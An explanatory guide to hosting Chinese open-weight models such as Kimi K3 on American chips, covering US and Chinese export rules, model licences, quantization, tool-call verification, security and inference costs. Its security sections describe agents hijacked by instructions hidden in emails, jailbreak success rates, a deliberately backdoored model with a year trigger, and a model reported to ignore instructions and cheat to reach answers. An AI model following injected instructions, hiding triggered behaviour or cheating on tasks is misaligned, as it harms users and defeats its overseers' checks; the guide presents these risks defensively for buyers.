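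A year later the company has spare capacity and wants to rent 500 B200s to Moonshot, Kimi K3's developer. The chips total 18 million TPP, one and a half times the threshold, and the customer is Chinese, so the cloud company needs a licence before it gives Moonshot access. It would need the same licence if Moonshot wanted to run an American model such as gpt-oss on the chips. The service for local users can continue as before, with the same Chinese model on the same kind of chip.

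Small changes to the arrangement can change the answer:

| What the cloud company does | TPP supplied to Chinese companies | Licence under § 744.24? |
|---|---|---|
| Serves Kimi K3 to local users on 400 B200s | 0 | No |
| Rents 500 B200s to Moonshot | 18.0 million | Yes |
| Rents 300 B200s to Moonshot | 10.8 million | No |
| Rents 300 B200s to Moonshot, and 50 more at a linked site | 12.6 million | Yes |
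| Rents 500 B200s to a Chinese shopping app for product recommendations | 18.0 million | No, under the exemption |
| Serves Kimi K3 to local users on 400 B200s and pays Moonshot a share of sales | 0 or 14.4 million, depending on the meaning of "for" | Probably not |

These answers cover only § 744.24. The cloud company's original import licence may have its own conditions, and a rental of any size to Moonshot could break them.

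The example partly answers a question raised in *The best AI you can own is Chinese*. Ferrari (2026) wrote there in July that it was "unsettled at best" how export controls apply to a Chinese model file on a server in Frankfurt or Dallas. The most important change to the controls since then is the November rule, which BIS based on where the customer is headquartered. Bresnick and the other two analysts who wrote about the rule days after it took effect also assume that it does not restrict such services, which is why they still object to those services.

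### When the provider pays the developer

The last row of the table is the difficult one. BIS describes the control as covering "direct or indirect access" to computing power "to or for" a Chinese company. A provider that pays Moonshot a share of what it earns from Kimi K3 is running its chips partly for Moonshot's benefit. BIS's summary of the rule doesn't mention royalties or model licences, so a provider has to judge from the rule's wording and purpose whether the control applies.

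The wording favours the provider. It applies only when the data centre supplies access to computing power, and a royalty gives Moonshot money instead. Moonshot cannot submit a job, train a model or decide which requests the chips process. The word "for" still has a meaning on this reading, since it covers a broker or shell company that rents chips on a Chinese laboratory's behalf.

The purpose of the restrictions is less clear. BIS writes in its summary that they are meant to hinder Chinese companies from training advanced models, and a royalty supports such training only indirectly, by paying for chips elsewhere. But BIS also mentions running such models in the background section. An official who wanted to read the rule broadly could argue that Moonshot gets a worldwide service from American chips without renting any, which is close to what the rule was supposed to prevent.

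The narrow reading seems more likely. Under the broad one, any large foreign service that paid Moonshot a royalty would need a licence, including those run by American cloud companies, and BIS would probably have announced such a large change openly. Past practice is a weaker guide than usual, though. BIS (2026) stated in its press release that officials at the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had drafted the rule and directed the work on it, so the way BIS usually interprets its rules may not settle what those officials meant.

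The details of the contract could change the answer. If Moonshot sells access to Kimi K3 under its own name and pays a Gulf company to run the servers, Moonshot is the customer, and every chip set aside for that service counts. This matters because SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to move training back to China but keep running their models overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI. A provider that sends users' conversations or large volumes of model output back to Moonshot is in a weaker position than one that sends only money, because Moonshot could train on that material and would then be getting something the chips produced.

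The question doesn't arise for a provider with fewer than 333 B200s, because even the broad reading leaves its total under the threshold of 12 million TPP. But a provider that owes Moonshot a royalty may well have more chips than that. Moonshot's terms apply above $20 million in annual sales, and 333 chips reach that figure only if each earns about $6.85 an hour, day and night. If its chips earn less, the provider passes the TPP threshold before it owes Moonshot anything. Providers of that size could ask BIS for a written opinion or raise the point in a public comment before January 19. Until they have an answer, they can at least write a contract that gives the developer no access to the servers and no control over capacity.

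A Chinese company that buys tokens from the Gulf service uses the chips indirectly, so its share probably counts, but BIS's summary gives no method for converting tokens into TPP. Few customers will be large enough for this to matter, though one that keeps several hundred chips busy would be.

### What the buyer promised in order to get the chips

A licence to import chips and the contract with the seller can both add conditions beyond the general rule. BIS does not publish individual licences, so the public terms of the big chip deals are only a partial guide to those conditions.

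The Gulf deals are the best-known examples. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 of Abu Dhabi and Humain of Saudi Arabia each to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s. In its announcement, the department made the approvals conditional on strict security and reporting requirements and did not mention which models the companies could run. Two months earlier, G42 had helped launch K2 Think, which is built on the Chinese model Qwen. Building on a Chinese model did not rule out an approval, though G42 may have accepted undisclosed conditions on which models it could run.

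The American AI Exports Program, the full-stack programme that Trump ordered in 2025, deals more directly with models. To qualify, a group of American companies has to offer data systems, security and applications along with the chips and models. The order sets this condition for sellers but doesn't forbid foreign buyers from installing a Chinese model on the same servers, and such a ban would be hard to check without inspecting them. However, the order also offers government financing for these packages, and a lender or seller could restrict which models the buyer runs through a clause in an individual contract.

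A buyer should therefore check its own documents for limits on models, customers and changes of use, and for any right of the seller or the US government to inspect. Limits on customers are the most likely, given BIS's concerns. A buyer still negotiating can ask for a sentence confirming that it may run any lawfully obtained open-weight model, so that it learns of any refusal before paying for the chips.

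Governments also have reason to monitor what companies on their territory do. BIS plans to watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule, and the possible consequences include import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the US control system. A ministry that runs a Chinese model for its own citizens gives Washington no grounds for such measures under the rule, but a data centre in the same country might if it quietly rents thousands of chips to a Chinese laboratory. The ministry could then have trouble with its next order of chips.

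### What the model's licence requires

Many Chinese models have licences with few conditions. The MIT licence on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash requires users only to keep the copyright notice. Alibaba published its Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0, which also grants rights to contributors' patents in the work and requires anyone who changes a file to say so. Under either licence, the buyer needs no contract with the developer and owes it no money, so the question of whether the buyer is supplying computing power "for" the developer does not arise.

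Bresnick reports that companies serving Kimi K3 must negotiate terms with its developer, Moonshot, if their annual sales exceed $20 million. These companies can still download the open weights, but they need Moonshot's agreement to build a business on the model.

How many companies this affects depends on what counts as sales. Only a successful provider would earn $20 million a year from K3 alone. If the figure means the whole company's revenue, a national telephone operator would exceed it even without any income from K3. A ministry that offers the model for free has no sales in the ordinary sense, but it may hire a cloud company that does. The buyer's lawyers should check how the licence defines sales and whether "serving" covers a company that uses K3 only for its own staff.

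Moonshot's terms have become stricter. Its 2025 licence for Kimi K2 was the MIT licence with an added requirement that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue prominently display the name "Kimi K2". A company that approved "Kimi" in 2025 and upgrades to K3 without reading the new licence could have to negotiate with Moonshot, so approvals should name the exact model version.

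The same goes for products built on someone else's model, such as Anysphere's Composer 2, which is based on Kimi. Some Western models also used Chinese models in training. According to Ferrari, the American company Thinking Machines disclosed that some of the training of its open model Inkling drew on Kimi K2.5. Training on another model's output is legally different from copying its weights, and Inkling has its own Apache 2.0 licence. If a product contains another model's weights, the buyer should ask the vendor which model it is and whether any conditions carry over.

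The law in the buyer's country can also restrict the use of Chinese models. In 2025, European regulators acted against DeepSeek's app, which sends what users type to servers in China. Germany's data protection authority asked Apple and Google to remove the app, and Italy's regulator blocked it from processing Italians' data. Those objections don't apply to a model on the buyer's own servers, because it sends nothing to China. However, some public bodies, including parts of the US government, restrict Chinese models on other grounds.

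### What Chinese law may add

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that concern models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreign users' access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports.

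The draft would exempt technology that is already public through an open-source release or a paper, so a buyer that has already downloaded DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or Kimi K3 would not need to apply for a licence. New open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

Access to the next version is less certain. Even simplified licensing requires approval, and a laboratory that needs approval before publishing a model might have to delay the release or hold back the strongest version. Until the final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Private arrangements are more exposed to the export rules than public downloads. The exemption for public technology would probably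 not cover an agreement by Moonshot to install an unpublished version of Kimi in Abu Dhabi, or to send engineers with unpublished software to make K3 run faster there.

The dispute over the American rule could make Beijing stricter. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that on November 17 the Chinese commerce ministry warned of countermeasures if the United States acted alone on remote access. Beijing could use the open-source exemption as leverage, although restricting free models would cut some of the influence China gains from them. A buyer that depends on a particular model can protect itself cheaply by keeping its own copy of the weights and licence text and recording when it downloaded them.

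## Getting a Chinese model to run correctly on a chip

An operator with permission to run a Chinese model must fit its weights in the chips' memory, in a number format the chips can handle, and the inference engine must have kernels for the model's design. The operator also has to check the model's answers, because a badly installed model usually still writes fluent text. A buyer who pays an inference provider by the token can leave installation to the provider but still needs to check the answers.

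### Fitting the weights into memory

The memory a model needs, in bytes, is its number of weights multiplied by the bits per weight, divided by eight. For Kimi K3, this gives 1.4 terabytes. The actual file is slightly larger, at about 1.5 terabytes in 96 pieces, according to Shakudo, a software company that installed K3 on AMD chips. It is larger because K3's format adds an eight-bit scale factor for every 32 weights, which raises the average from 4 to 4.25 bits per weight, and because Moonshot kept a small part of the model at higher precision.

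The chips also need memory for the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for each token the model reads or writes. This saves the model from processing the whole conversation again to produce the next token. The cache grows with the length of each conversation and the number of users.

| Server with eight chips | Memory per chip | Total | Left after loading K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 640 GB | Does not fit |
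| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 1,128 GB | Does not fit |
| AMD MI300X | 192 GB | 1,536 GB | About 36 GB |
| AMD MI325X | 256 GB | 2,048 GB | About 550 GB |
| Nvidia B300 or AMD MI355X | 288 GB | 2,304 GB | About 800 GB |

Eight H100s can hold less than half of the model file. Holding the weights alone would take nineteen, which in practice means three servers, and the links between servers are much slower than those inside them. Shakudo judged that even the MI300X had too little memory and used eight MI325Xs.

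How many users fit in the remaining space depends on the model's design. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 93 attention layers, of which 24 use a method whose cache grows with the text and 69 use a newer method that keeps a summary of fixed size. If each of the 24 stores as much per token as the similar layers in DeepSeek's V3 (576 numbers of two bytes each), a million-token conversation, about the longest K3 accepts, would take up 29 GB. Eight MI300Xs could then hold one conversation of that length, and eight B300s could hold at most 27, or several hundred conversations of 50,000 tokens.

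### Number formats and what conversion costs

Storing each weight in fewer bits saves memory and lets the chip read the model faster, but makes the weight less exact. An eight-bit format (FP8) has 256 possible codes, while a four-bit format (FP4) has sixteen, which stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives. To cover large and small weights with so few values, the format gives each block of neighbouring weights a shared scale factor. For example, a weight of 0.07 in a block with a scale of 1/64 becomes 4.48 when divided by the scale. The nearest available value is 4, so the chip calculates with 4/64, or 0.0625, an error of 11%. Individual errors of this size are normal, and they partly cancel out over thousands of weights.

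The 4-bit variants differ mainly in their scales. MXFP4, an open standard that K3 uses, has one scale for every 32 weights, and each scale must be a power of two. Nvidia's NVFP4 has a finer scale for every 16 weights, so it is more exact but takes about 4.5 bits per weight. INT4 differs in the weights themselves, which it stores as one of sixteen evenly spaced values.

| Chips | Calculate directly in FP8 | Calculate directly in FP4 |
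|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | Yes | No |
| AMD MI300X and MI325X | Yes | No |
| Google TPU v7 (Ironwood) | Yes | No |
| Nvidia B200 and B300 | Yes | Yes, MXFP4 and NVFP4 |
| AMD MI355X | Yes | Yes, MXFP4 |

A chip without FP4 circuits can still store four-bit weights. Software expands them to a wider format just before the multiplication, so the operator saves memory but doesn't get the faster arithmetic. Nvidia's *Kimi-K3* page lists only Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, as supported hardware. This is best read as a list of the chips Nvidia will help with, since Shakudo ran K3 on chips without FP4 circuits by converting the weights to INT4 as they loaded.

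The loss from conversion depends partly on how the developer trained the model. Moonshot trained K3 with the rounding in place from fine-tuning onward, as Nvidia notes, so the model could adjust to it. The four-bit file is therefore the finished model rather than a compressed copy of a better one. Converting it to a different four-bit format rounds the weights a second time. *Kimi K3 W4AFP8*, a converted copy for chips that calculate in FP8, stores the experts in INT4 with one scale for every 128 weights. It scored within two standard errors of Moonshot's published results on all four benchmarks its makers ran. Any loss was too small to distinguish from chance on those tests, though it could still matter in work they didn't cover.

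The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), faced a similar choice when it tested a Chinese model for *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Its staff followed a procedure that any buyer can copy. They downloaded the weights and ran them on rented H200, B200 and B300 chips. They chose the FP8 version over the 16-bit one because Z.ai seems to serve FP8 to its own customers. Then they repeated two of Z.ai's published benchmarks and got the same results, which made a serious installation error unlikely.

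### Dividing the model among chips

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. In each of 92 layers, a small router chooses 16 of 896 experts to process each token, and two more experts process every token. Each expert is a block of about 33 million weights, based on the dimensions on the model card. The experts that the routers choose from contain about 2.7 trillion weights in total, or 97% of the model, so how well the chips work depends largely on where the operator places these experts.

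A chip takes much longer to read an expert's weights from memory than to multiply a token by them, so it should apply them to as many tokens as possible each time it reads them. But the router sends each expert only one token in 56 on average. To give each expert ten tokens, an operator needs about 560 in progress at once, which means serving many users together.

Spreading the experts over more chips makes this easier. Each chip holds 112 experts per layer when there are eight chips, but only 14 when there are 64, so it has less to read at each step and more memory free for users' text. However, the chips must communicate constantly. In each of the 92 layers, they send a token's numbers to the chips holding its experts and then collect the results, which makes 184 exchanges per token. At 50 tokens a second, or one every 20 milliseconds, that leaves about a tenth of a millisecond for each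 exchange and its arithmetic, unless the model drafts several tokens at a time.

Links inside a server are fast enough for this, but ordinary network links between servers can be a bottleneck. Nvidia's 72-chip racks avoid it. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) measured the effect with DeepSeek's R1. At 60 tokens per second per user, each chip in a GB200 rack produced nearly three times as much text as a B200 in an ordinary setup. At 130 tokens per second, the rack had almost no advantage, because an operator can reach such speeds only by serving few users at once, and the work then fits within one eight-chip server.

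Large operators also use separate groups of chips to read prompts and write answers. The engine processes all of a prompt's tokens in parallel, so the chip's arithmetic speed limits reading. It writes the answer one token at a time and rereads the weights and cache for each, so memory speed limits writing. If the same chips do both jobs, a long prompt from one user can delay everyone else's answers. With separate groups, one reads the prompt and sends the finished KV cache to the other, which writes the answer. For a 100,000-token prompt to K3, the cache would be about 2.8 GB by the estimate above, and a 400-gigabit network link could carry it in about a twentieth of a second. This separation needs good links, though not nearly as good as those needed for spreading the experts.

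Prompts for coding agents have become very long. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes a test in which the median request is 140,000 tokens, about 99% of which an ideal cache could supply from earlier steps. If an operator discards the cache too early, its chips have to process the same text repeatedly. A company with a few hundred employees and short prompts can ignore most of this and use a single server.

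### Kernels and release-day support

An engine can reuse existing kernels only for operations it already supports. K3 needs new kernels for the 69 layers that use the newer attention method and for its activation function, a small calculation inside each expert. Without them, the engine may fail to load the model, or it may build the missing operation out of many generic steps, which is slow.

Kernels can greatly affect speed even once a model is running. SemiAnalysis calculated that eight B200s can read GLM-5's active weights from memory fast enough to give a single user about 3,000 tokens per second. The fastest result from a conventional engine was 256, mainly because such engines lose time starting thousands of small kernels one after another. TileRT, a program that merges the whole writing phase into one kernel, reached 494 on eight B200s. But it can serve only one request at a time.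 In August it supported only GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V3.2, and a new attention method makes much of its tuning useless.

Model developers, chip makers and volunteers all write kernels, often in the same open-source project. Moonshot works directly with the vLLM and SGLang developers and gives inference providers early access to test models, according to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. AMD has its own kernel library, AITER, and engine, ATOM. AMD's *Kimi K2.5 / K2.6 / K2.7-Code in MXFP4 Set a New Benchmark* describes ATOM running these one-trillion-weight models on four MI355X chips, so an eight-chip server holds two copies.

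The work is often slow and detailed. In March 2026 the SGLang project adopted an AITER kernel that picks the experts for each token in Alibaba's Qwen3.5. The kernel alone was 1.3 to 6.3 times faster than the one it replaced, but SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Qwen3.5 397B-A17B Inference* reports a test in which it raised the throughput of the whole system by only 1.9%. The developers also checked that the model's score on a set of school mathematics problems had changed by no more than 0.001. A buyer should expect a check like this with every change, because a faster kernel is not worth having if it introduces even a small mistake.

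Companies often announce "day-zero support" for a new model, which usually means that a particular version of an engine can load the model on particular chips and answer requests. The announcement is little guide to speed, or to whether other number formats and tool use work. SemiAnalysis reports that AMD's FP8 setup for GLM-5 on the MI355X arrived 14 weeks after the model. SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Kimi K2.5 Inference* found that software updates raised Kimi K2.5's throughput on the same chip 7.7-fold in 25 days, so anyone who judged the chip in the first week would have badly underrated it.

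In February 2026 the official version of vLLM still crashed on the MI355X, so Patel and colleagues had to test with an older, modified copy. They also found that AMD's optimizations worked well one at a time but poorly together, especially when they combined FP4 with separate reading and writing and widely spread experts. Support seems to have come sooner for newer models. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on MI355X* has FP4 results from August 12, about two weeks after the weights were due to be released. A buyer should ask a supplier which engine version, number format and speed its claim of support covers, and keep that version until a newer one has passed the same tests.

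### Checking that the answers are right

Installation faults most often show up in tool calling. A tool call is a short piece of text, in an exact format, that the model outputs to have other software do something, such as look up a booking. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to match Moonshot's own service using the published weights of Kimi K2. On 4,000 test requests, Moonshot's service made 1,286 tool calls with no format errors. The engineer ran the same weights on vLLM with default settings and called the results "broken".

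The likely causes in such cases are two small pieces of software around the model, though a buyer who doesn't know this will probably blame the model itself. A template arranges the conversation in the format used in the model's training, and a parser finds the tool calls in the model's output. If the template leaves out a marker, the model may answer in prose when it should have called a tool. If the parser is too strict or too loose, it can miss a valid call or pass on an invalid one.

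Moonshot found "significant differences" in tool calling between companies that serve its weights, and published a test, Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, so that customers could compare them. The test has two main scores. Schema accuracy is the share of tool calls with correctly formatted contents. Trigger similarity measures whether the provider's copy calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's service:

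similarity = 2a ÷ (2a + b + c)

Here *a* is the number of requests on which both call a tool, *b* the number on which only the provider's copy does, and *c* the number on which only Moonshot's does. Suppose that, out of 4,000 requests, Moonshot's service calls a tool on 1,286, the provider's copy on 1,200, and both on 1,000. The similarity is 2,000 ÷ 2,486, or 0.80. The rough pass mark in *k2_verifier*, a version of the test in the open-source testing package EvalScope, is 0.73, so this provider passes even though its decision differed from Moonshot's on 486 requests.

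The pass mark has to be fairly loose because models generate text partly at random. Even Moonshot's standard and fast services made different numbers of tool calls on the same requests (1,286 and 1,301). This randomness does not justify a loose standard for schema accuracy, which a buyer can reasonably expect to be close to 100%.

Other faults need other tests. Moonshot's newer set covers several of them, and a check in EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)* covers the settings:

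| Fault | What the user notices | Test that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the KV cache, or too much lost in conversion | Short answers are fine, long ones go wrong | Competition mathematics with long solutions (AIME 2025) |
| Wrong template or parser | Missing or malformed tool calls | The two tool-call scores |
| Wrong preparation of images | Good answers about text, poor ones about pictures | Questions about varied images (MMMU Pro) |
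| Wrong settings for randomness | Quality varies for no clear reason | Requests with forbidden settings, which the service should reject |
| Several small errors together | Agents fail on long tasks | Real programming tasks (SWE-Bench) |

The wording of the instructions also affects a model's scores. CAISI's mathematics scores for GLM-5.2 were 5 to 10% lower without a short prompt from Z.ai that told the model how to lay out its answer. A buyer who compares two providers should therefore give both the same instructions and settings.

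Moonshot has a commercial interest in these tests, since it sells access to Kimi and its own service is the standard others must match. But the tests are mostly open, so a buyer can run them and check the results independently. It also helps to send a few hundred typical requests from the buyer's own work, with anything confidential removed, to both Moonshot's service and the candidate provider, and compare their answers. Repeating this after every update would catch a provider that quietly switches to a number format that is cheaper to run.

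### Security: what hosting the model removes

A correctly installed model can still be unsafe. Hosting it on servers the developer doesn't control solves some of the problems people associate with Chinese AI, but not those that come from the weights.

| Risk | When the operator hosts the model |
|---|---|
| The developer receives users' text | Gone, if the servers block unapproved outgoing connections |
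| The developer changes or withdraws the service | Gone for a copy already downloaded |
| Harmful program code comes with the download | Remains, but the operator can inspect and refuse the code |
| Text in an email or document hijacks an agent | Remains |
| Users persuade the model to give dangerous help | Remains, and the operator has to supply the filters |
| Answers follow the Chinese government's line | Remains, though further training may reduce it |
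| A secret trigger sets off harmful behaviour | Remains |

The third risk is the easiest to deal with. K3's weights come in a format called safetensors, which stores numbers and their labels and cannot run code. Some older formats can run code when opened, and a download may also include program files. An operator should refuse those formats and read any program files before running them. It should also compare the download's checksum (a short code calculated from its contents) with the developer's, because anyone can upload a modified copy under a similar name.

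Hijacking is probably the most serious everyday risk for a company that gives a model access to its systems. An attacker hides an instruction in material the agent will read, such as an email that tells it to forward passwords. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models in September 2025 and found that agents running on the most secure one were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

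GLM-5.2 did much better in July 2026. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks through emails, calendar entries and documents, and none worked. It then used an automated system that kept generating new attacks, which GLM-5.2 resisted for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. The second test is weaker evidence because it covered only one attacker goal and one route of attack. Still, the difference between DeepSeek in 2025 and GLM-5.2 suggests that resistance to hijacking depends much more on the particular model than on its country of origin.

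Chinese models have weaker safeguards against misuse than American models. In the 2025 tests, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but it refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to build working attack software. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than American models did. Anyone with the weights can also remove the safeguards, which the House Homeland Security Committee says takes a few thousand dollars of computing. Operators of public chatbots therefore need a separate filter in front of the model.

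The government tests of Kimi cover less of the risk to an operator. CAISI found in November 2025 that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measured how well K3 could attack others. K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers first published these results on July 23, before the planned release of the weights, and did not report on hijacking. A buyer who wants to use K3 as an agent has to test for that separately.

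In CAISI's 2025 tests, DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did. This matters a great deal for a school or a news service, but very little for a program that sorts invoices.

CAISI is not neutral. It is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls, and Howard Lutnick, then Commerce Secretary, presented the DeepSeek results as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI's numbers on hijacking and jailbreaking are specific enough for others to check, and it also published a good result for GLM-5.2.

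In October 2026 the security firm Irregular reported a different problem with Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, which repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, adds that the model reached some right answers by cheating. Hosting doesn't help with this, and neither does a tool-call test, since a model can send a correctly formatted request for something it was told not to do.

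### What the September advisory found

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. According to their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the companies took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, partly through resellers that hid who the customers were. The agencies say Moonshot used answers from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

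The agencies say DeepSeek copied several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. This discrepancy is a reason not to rely on the finer details of the accusation, though it doesn't disprove the main claim.

The advisory is about how the companies trained their models. Its summary does not allege that any published weights contain a backdoor, and its recommendations are for American AI companies, not people who run Chinese models. But the agencies advise American companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, to make the copied material less useful. If this works, a future Chinese model could pick up errors that its developer doesn't know about, which gives buyers another reason to test each new version on their own work.

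### What tests cannot exclude

A backdoor is behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic deliberately built a model with one. It wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security holes when the year was 2024, and further safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. Nobody has publicly shown a deliberate backdoor in a major Chinese model, but ordinary testing would be unlikely to find one. K3 has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, so a trigger just five tokens long could be any of roughly 10²⁶ sequences. Reading the weights wouldn't reliably reveal a backdoor either, because researchers cannot yet work out everything a model will do from its trillions of weights.

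Testing can also miss ordinary faults. If a model makes no serious mistakes in 3,000 trials, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one in 1,000, provided real requests resemble the trials. At Airbnb's volume, a rate of one in 1,000 would mean about 330 serious mistakes a day.

The same is true of American weights, and a buyer has to judge which developer might have a motive and might come under pressure from its government. The buyer can also limit the harm a model could do. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that an organization hosting the model must handle access controls, logging and monitoring itself. A model that drafts replies for a clerk to approve needs few permissions. One that writes and installs software can do far more damage, so it should work in an isolated environment without long-lived passwords,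 and a person or a model from another developer should review its code before anyone uses it.

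## Measuring cost and speed on American chips

Once a Chinese model runs correctly, its cost per token depends on the chip, the software, the kind of request and how fast each user wants text. The most detailed public measurements come from SemiAnalysis's InferenceX benchmark, in which Kimi K3 costs about ten cents per million tokens on Nvidia's B300. That figure is calculated correctly, but most of the tokens it covers are cheap ones, and it assumes a server that is never idle. A buyer who compares it directly with a price list will probably overestimate the savings.

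### How InferenceX works

The model list in SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* has 22 entries, 19 of them Chinese. The other three are OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Meta's Llama 3.3 and Muse Spark Open. The chips are almost all American designs that a buyer could rent: Nvidia's, from the A100 to the new Vera Rubin rack; AMD's MI300X, MI325X and MI355X; and Google's TPU7x (Ironwood). The chip list also includes OpenAI's Jalapeño but not Amazon's Trainium. The serving engines include vLLM, SGLang, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM and AMD's ATOM.

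Each result comes from a script in a public repository, and SemiAnalysis publishes the log of every run. Anyone with the same chips can repeat a test. The firm reruns a test when the software or the settings change, so the results change from week to week and any figure quoted from them needs a date.

InferenceX uses two kinds of workload. In the older, fixed-length kind, every request has the same size, for example 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output ("8K/1K"), and no request reuses text from an earlier one. This models summarizing separate documents fairly well but models coding agents poorly, because an agent resends the whole conversation at every step with a little more text at the end.

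SemiAnalysis released AgentX, its benchmark for agents, in August 2026. The firm's staff used Claude Code and Codex, two American coding agents, through a program that recorded the size and timing of each request. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) valued the recorded use at more than $3 million. The firm published 393 of the sessions with the content removed. The median request has 142,016 input tokens and 444 output tokens, according to SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference*.

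A test replays these sessions on the chip. Filler text replaces the original words but repeats wherever the original repeated, so the engine can reuse its cache as it would in real work. Each simulated agent waits for its answer, pauses for as long as the original agent spent using a tool, and then sends the next request. After a warm-up that fills the cache, SemiAnalysis measures for an hour. It then repeats the test with more agents at once. Each run gives one point on a curve of speed per user against the chip's total output.

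In speculative decoding, a small model guesses several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. The small model guesses unusually well or badly on meaningless filler text, so AgentX fixes the number of accepted guesses at the average for real coding tasks. The benchmark cannot measure whether the model wrote good code, so a buyer has to test that separately.

Much of the hardware comes from companies with an interest in the results. On the project's GitHub page, SemiAnalysis thanks Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for access to a GB200 rack and B200 chips, and Oracle, CoreWeave, Crusoe, Nebius, TensorWave and Together AI for computing time. All six companies rent out chips or sell access to models running on them. The public logs make invented results unlikely. A more realistic worry is that the results favor the chips that engineers have worked on most. Quilici and colleagues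 count more than 70 changes that developers made to serving engines with AgentX as their target. They also explain that the older H100 and H200 do badly on Kimi K3 partly because neither Nvidia nor the vLLM developers have concentrated on them. A buyer running unusual requests on older chips should therefore expect worse results than one running coding agents on new chips.

### From tokens per second to dollars

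The cost per million tokens is the cost of a chip for an hour divided by the number of tokens it processes in that hour, in millions:

cost = hourly cost × 1,000,000 ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600)

SemiAnalysis puts the hourly cost of a B300 at $2.26. Its *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* reports, in the August 21 results, that a B300 processed 6,083 tokens per second while giving each user 50 tokens per second. At that rate, a B300 processes 21.9 million tokens an hour, which works out to $0.103 per million tokens.

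Outsiders can check the measured tokens per second, but the hourly cost is an estimate from a model that SemiAnalysis sells. The estimate is low because it describes a very large cloud company that owns its chips. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T — GB300 NVL72 vs MI355X Performance per Dollar* lists $1.73 an hour for a B200, $2.31 for each chip in a GB300 rack and $1.50 for AMD's MI355X. Other buyers pay more. SemiAnalysis puts the retail rental price of an MI355X at $2.10 an hour, which raises every cost on that chip by 40%.

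SemiAnalysis' *Cheapest GPU for Kimi K3* explains that the dollar figures cover input and output tokens together. They evidently also include cached input, which the chip looks up instead of processing again. In SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200*, a B200 processed 1,599 tokens per second on the fixed 8K/1K workload, at $0.30 per million tokens. A month later, the same model on the same chip, at the same speed per user, cost less than a cent per million tokens on AgentX. Better software explains some of that fortyfold difference, but most of it must come from cached text, which costs little to reuse.

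At $0.103 per million tokens, the typical AgentX request to Kimi K3 costs about 1.5 cents. Nearly all of its 142,460 tokens are input, and the user gets 444 tokens of new text. If the whole cost is assigned to those output tokens, it comes to about $33 per million. Both figures describe the same work on the same server, so the $0.103 figure is not comparable with a provider's price for output.

Cost also rises steeply with the speed each user gets. A chip works most cheaply when it serves many users together, but every user then waits longer for each token. The fixed-length results for DeepSeek V4 Pro on a GB300 rack, in SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 1.6T — GB300 NVL72 vs MI300X*, show how large the effect is:

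| Speed per user (tokens per second) | Tokens per second per chip | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 71 | 9,507 | $0.07 |
| 129 | 3,507 | $0.19 |
| 187 | 502 | $1.25 |

Users get text 2.6 times as fast in the last row as in the first, but each token costs about 18 times as much. Even 71 tokens per second is around 50 words per second, much faster than anyone reads. A ministry that wants a chatbot for its staff therefore has little reason to pay for more speed, though a company might pay for it if its programmers have to wait for an agent to finish long tasks.

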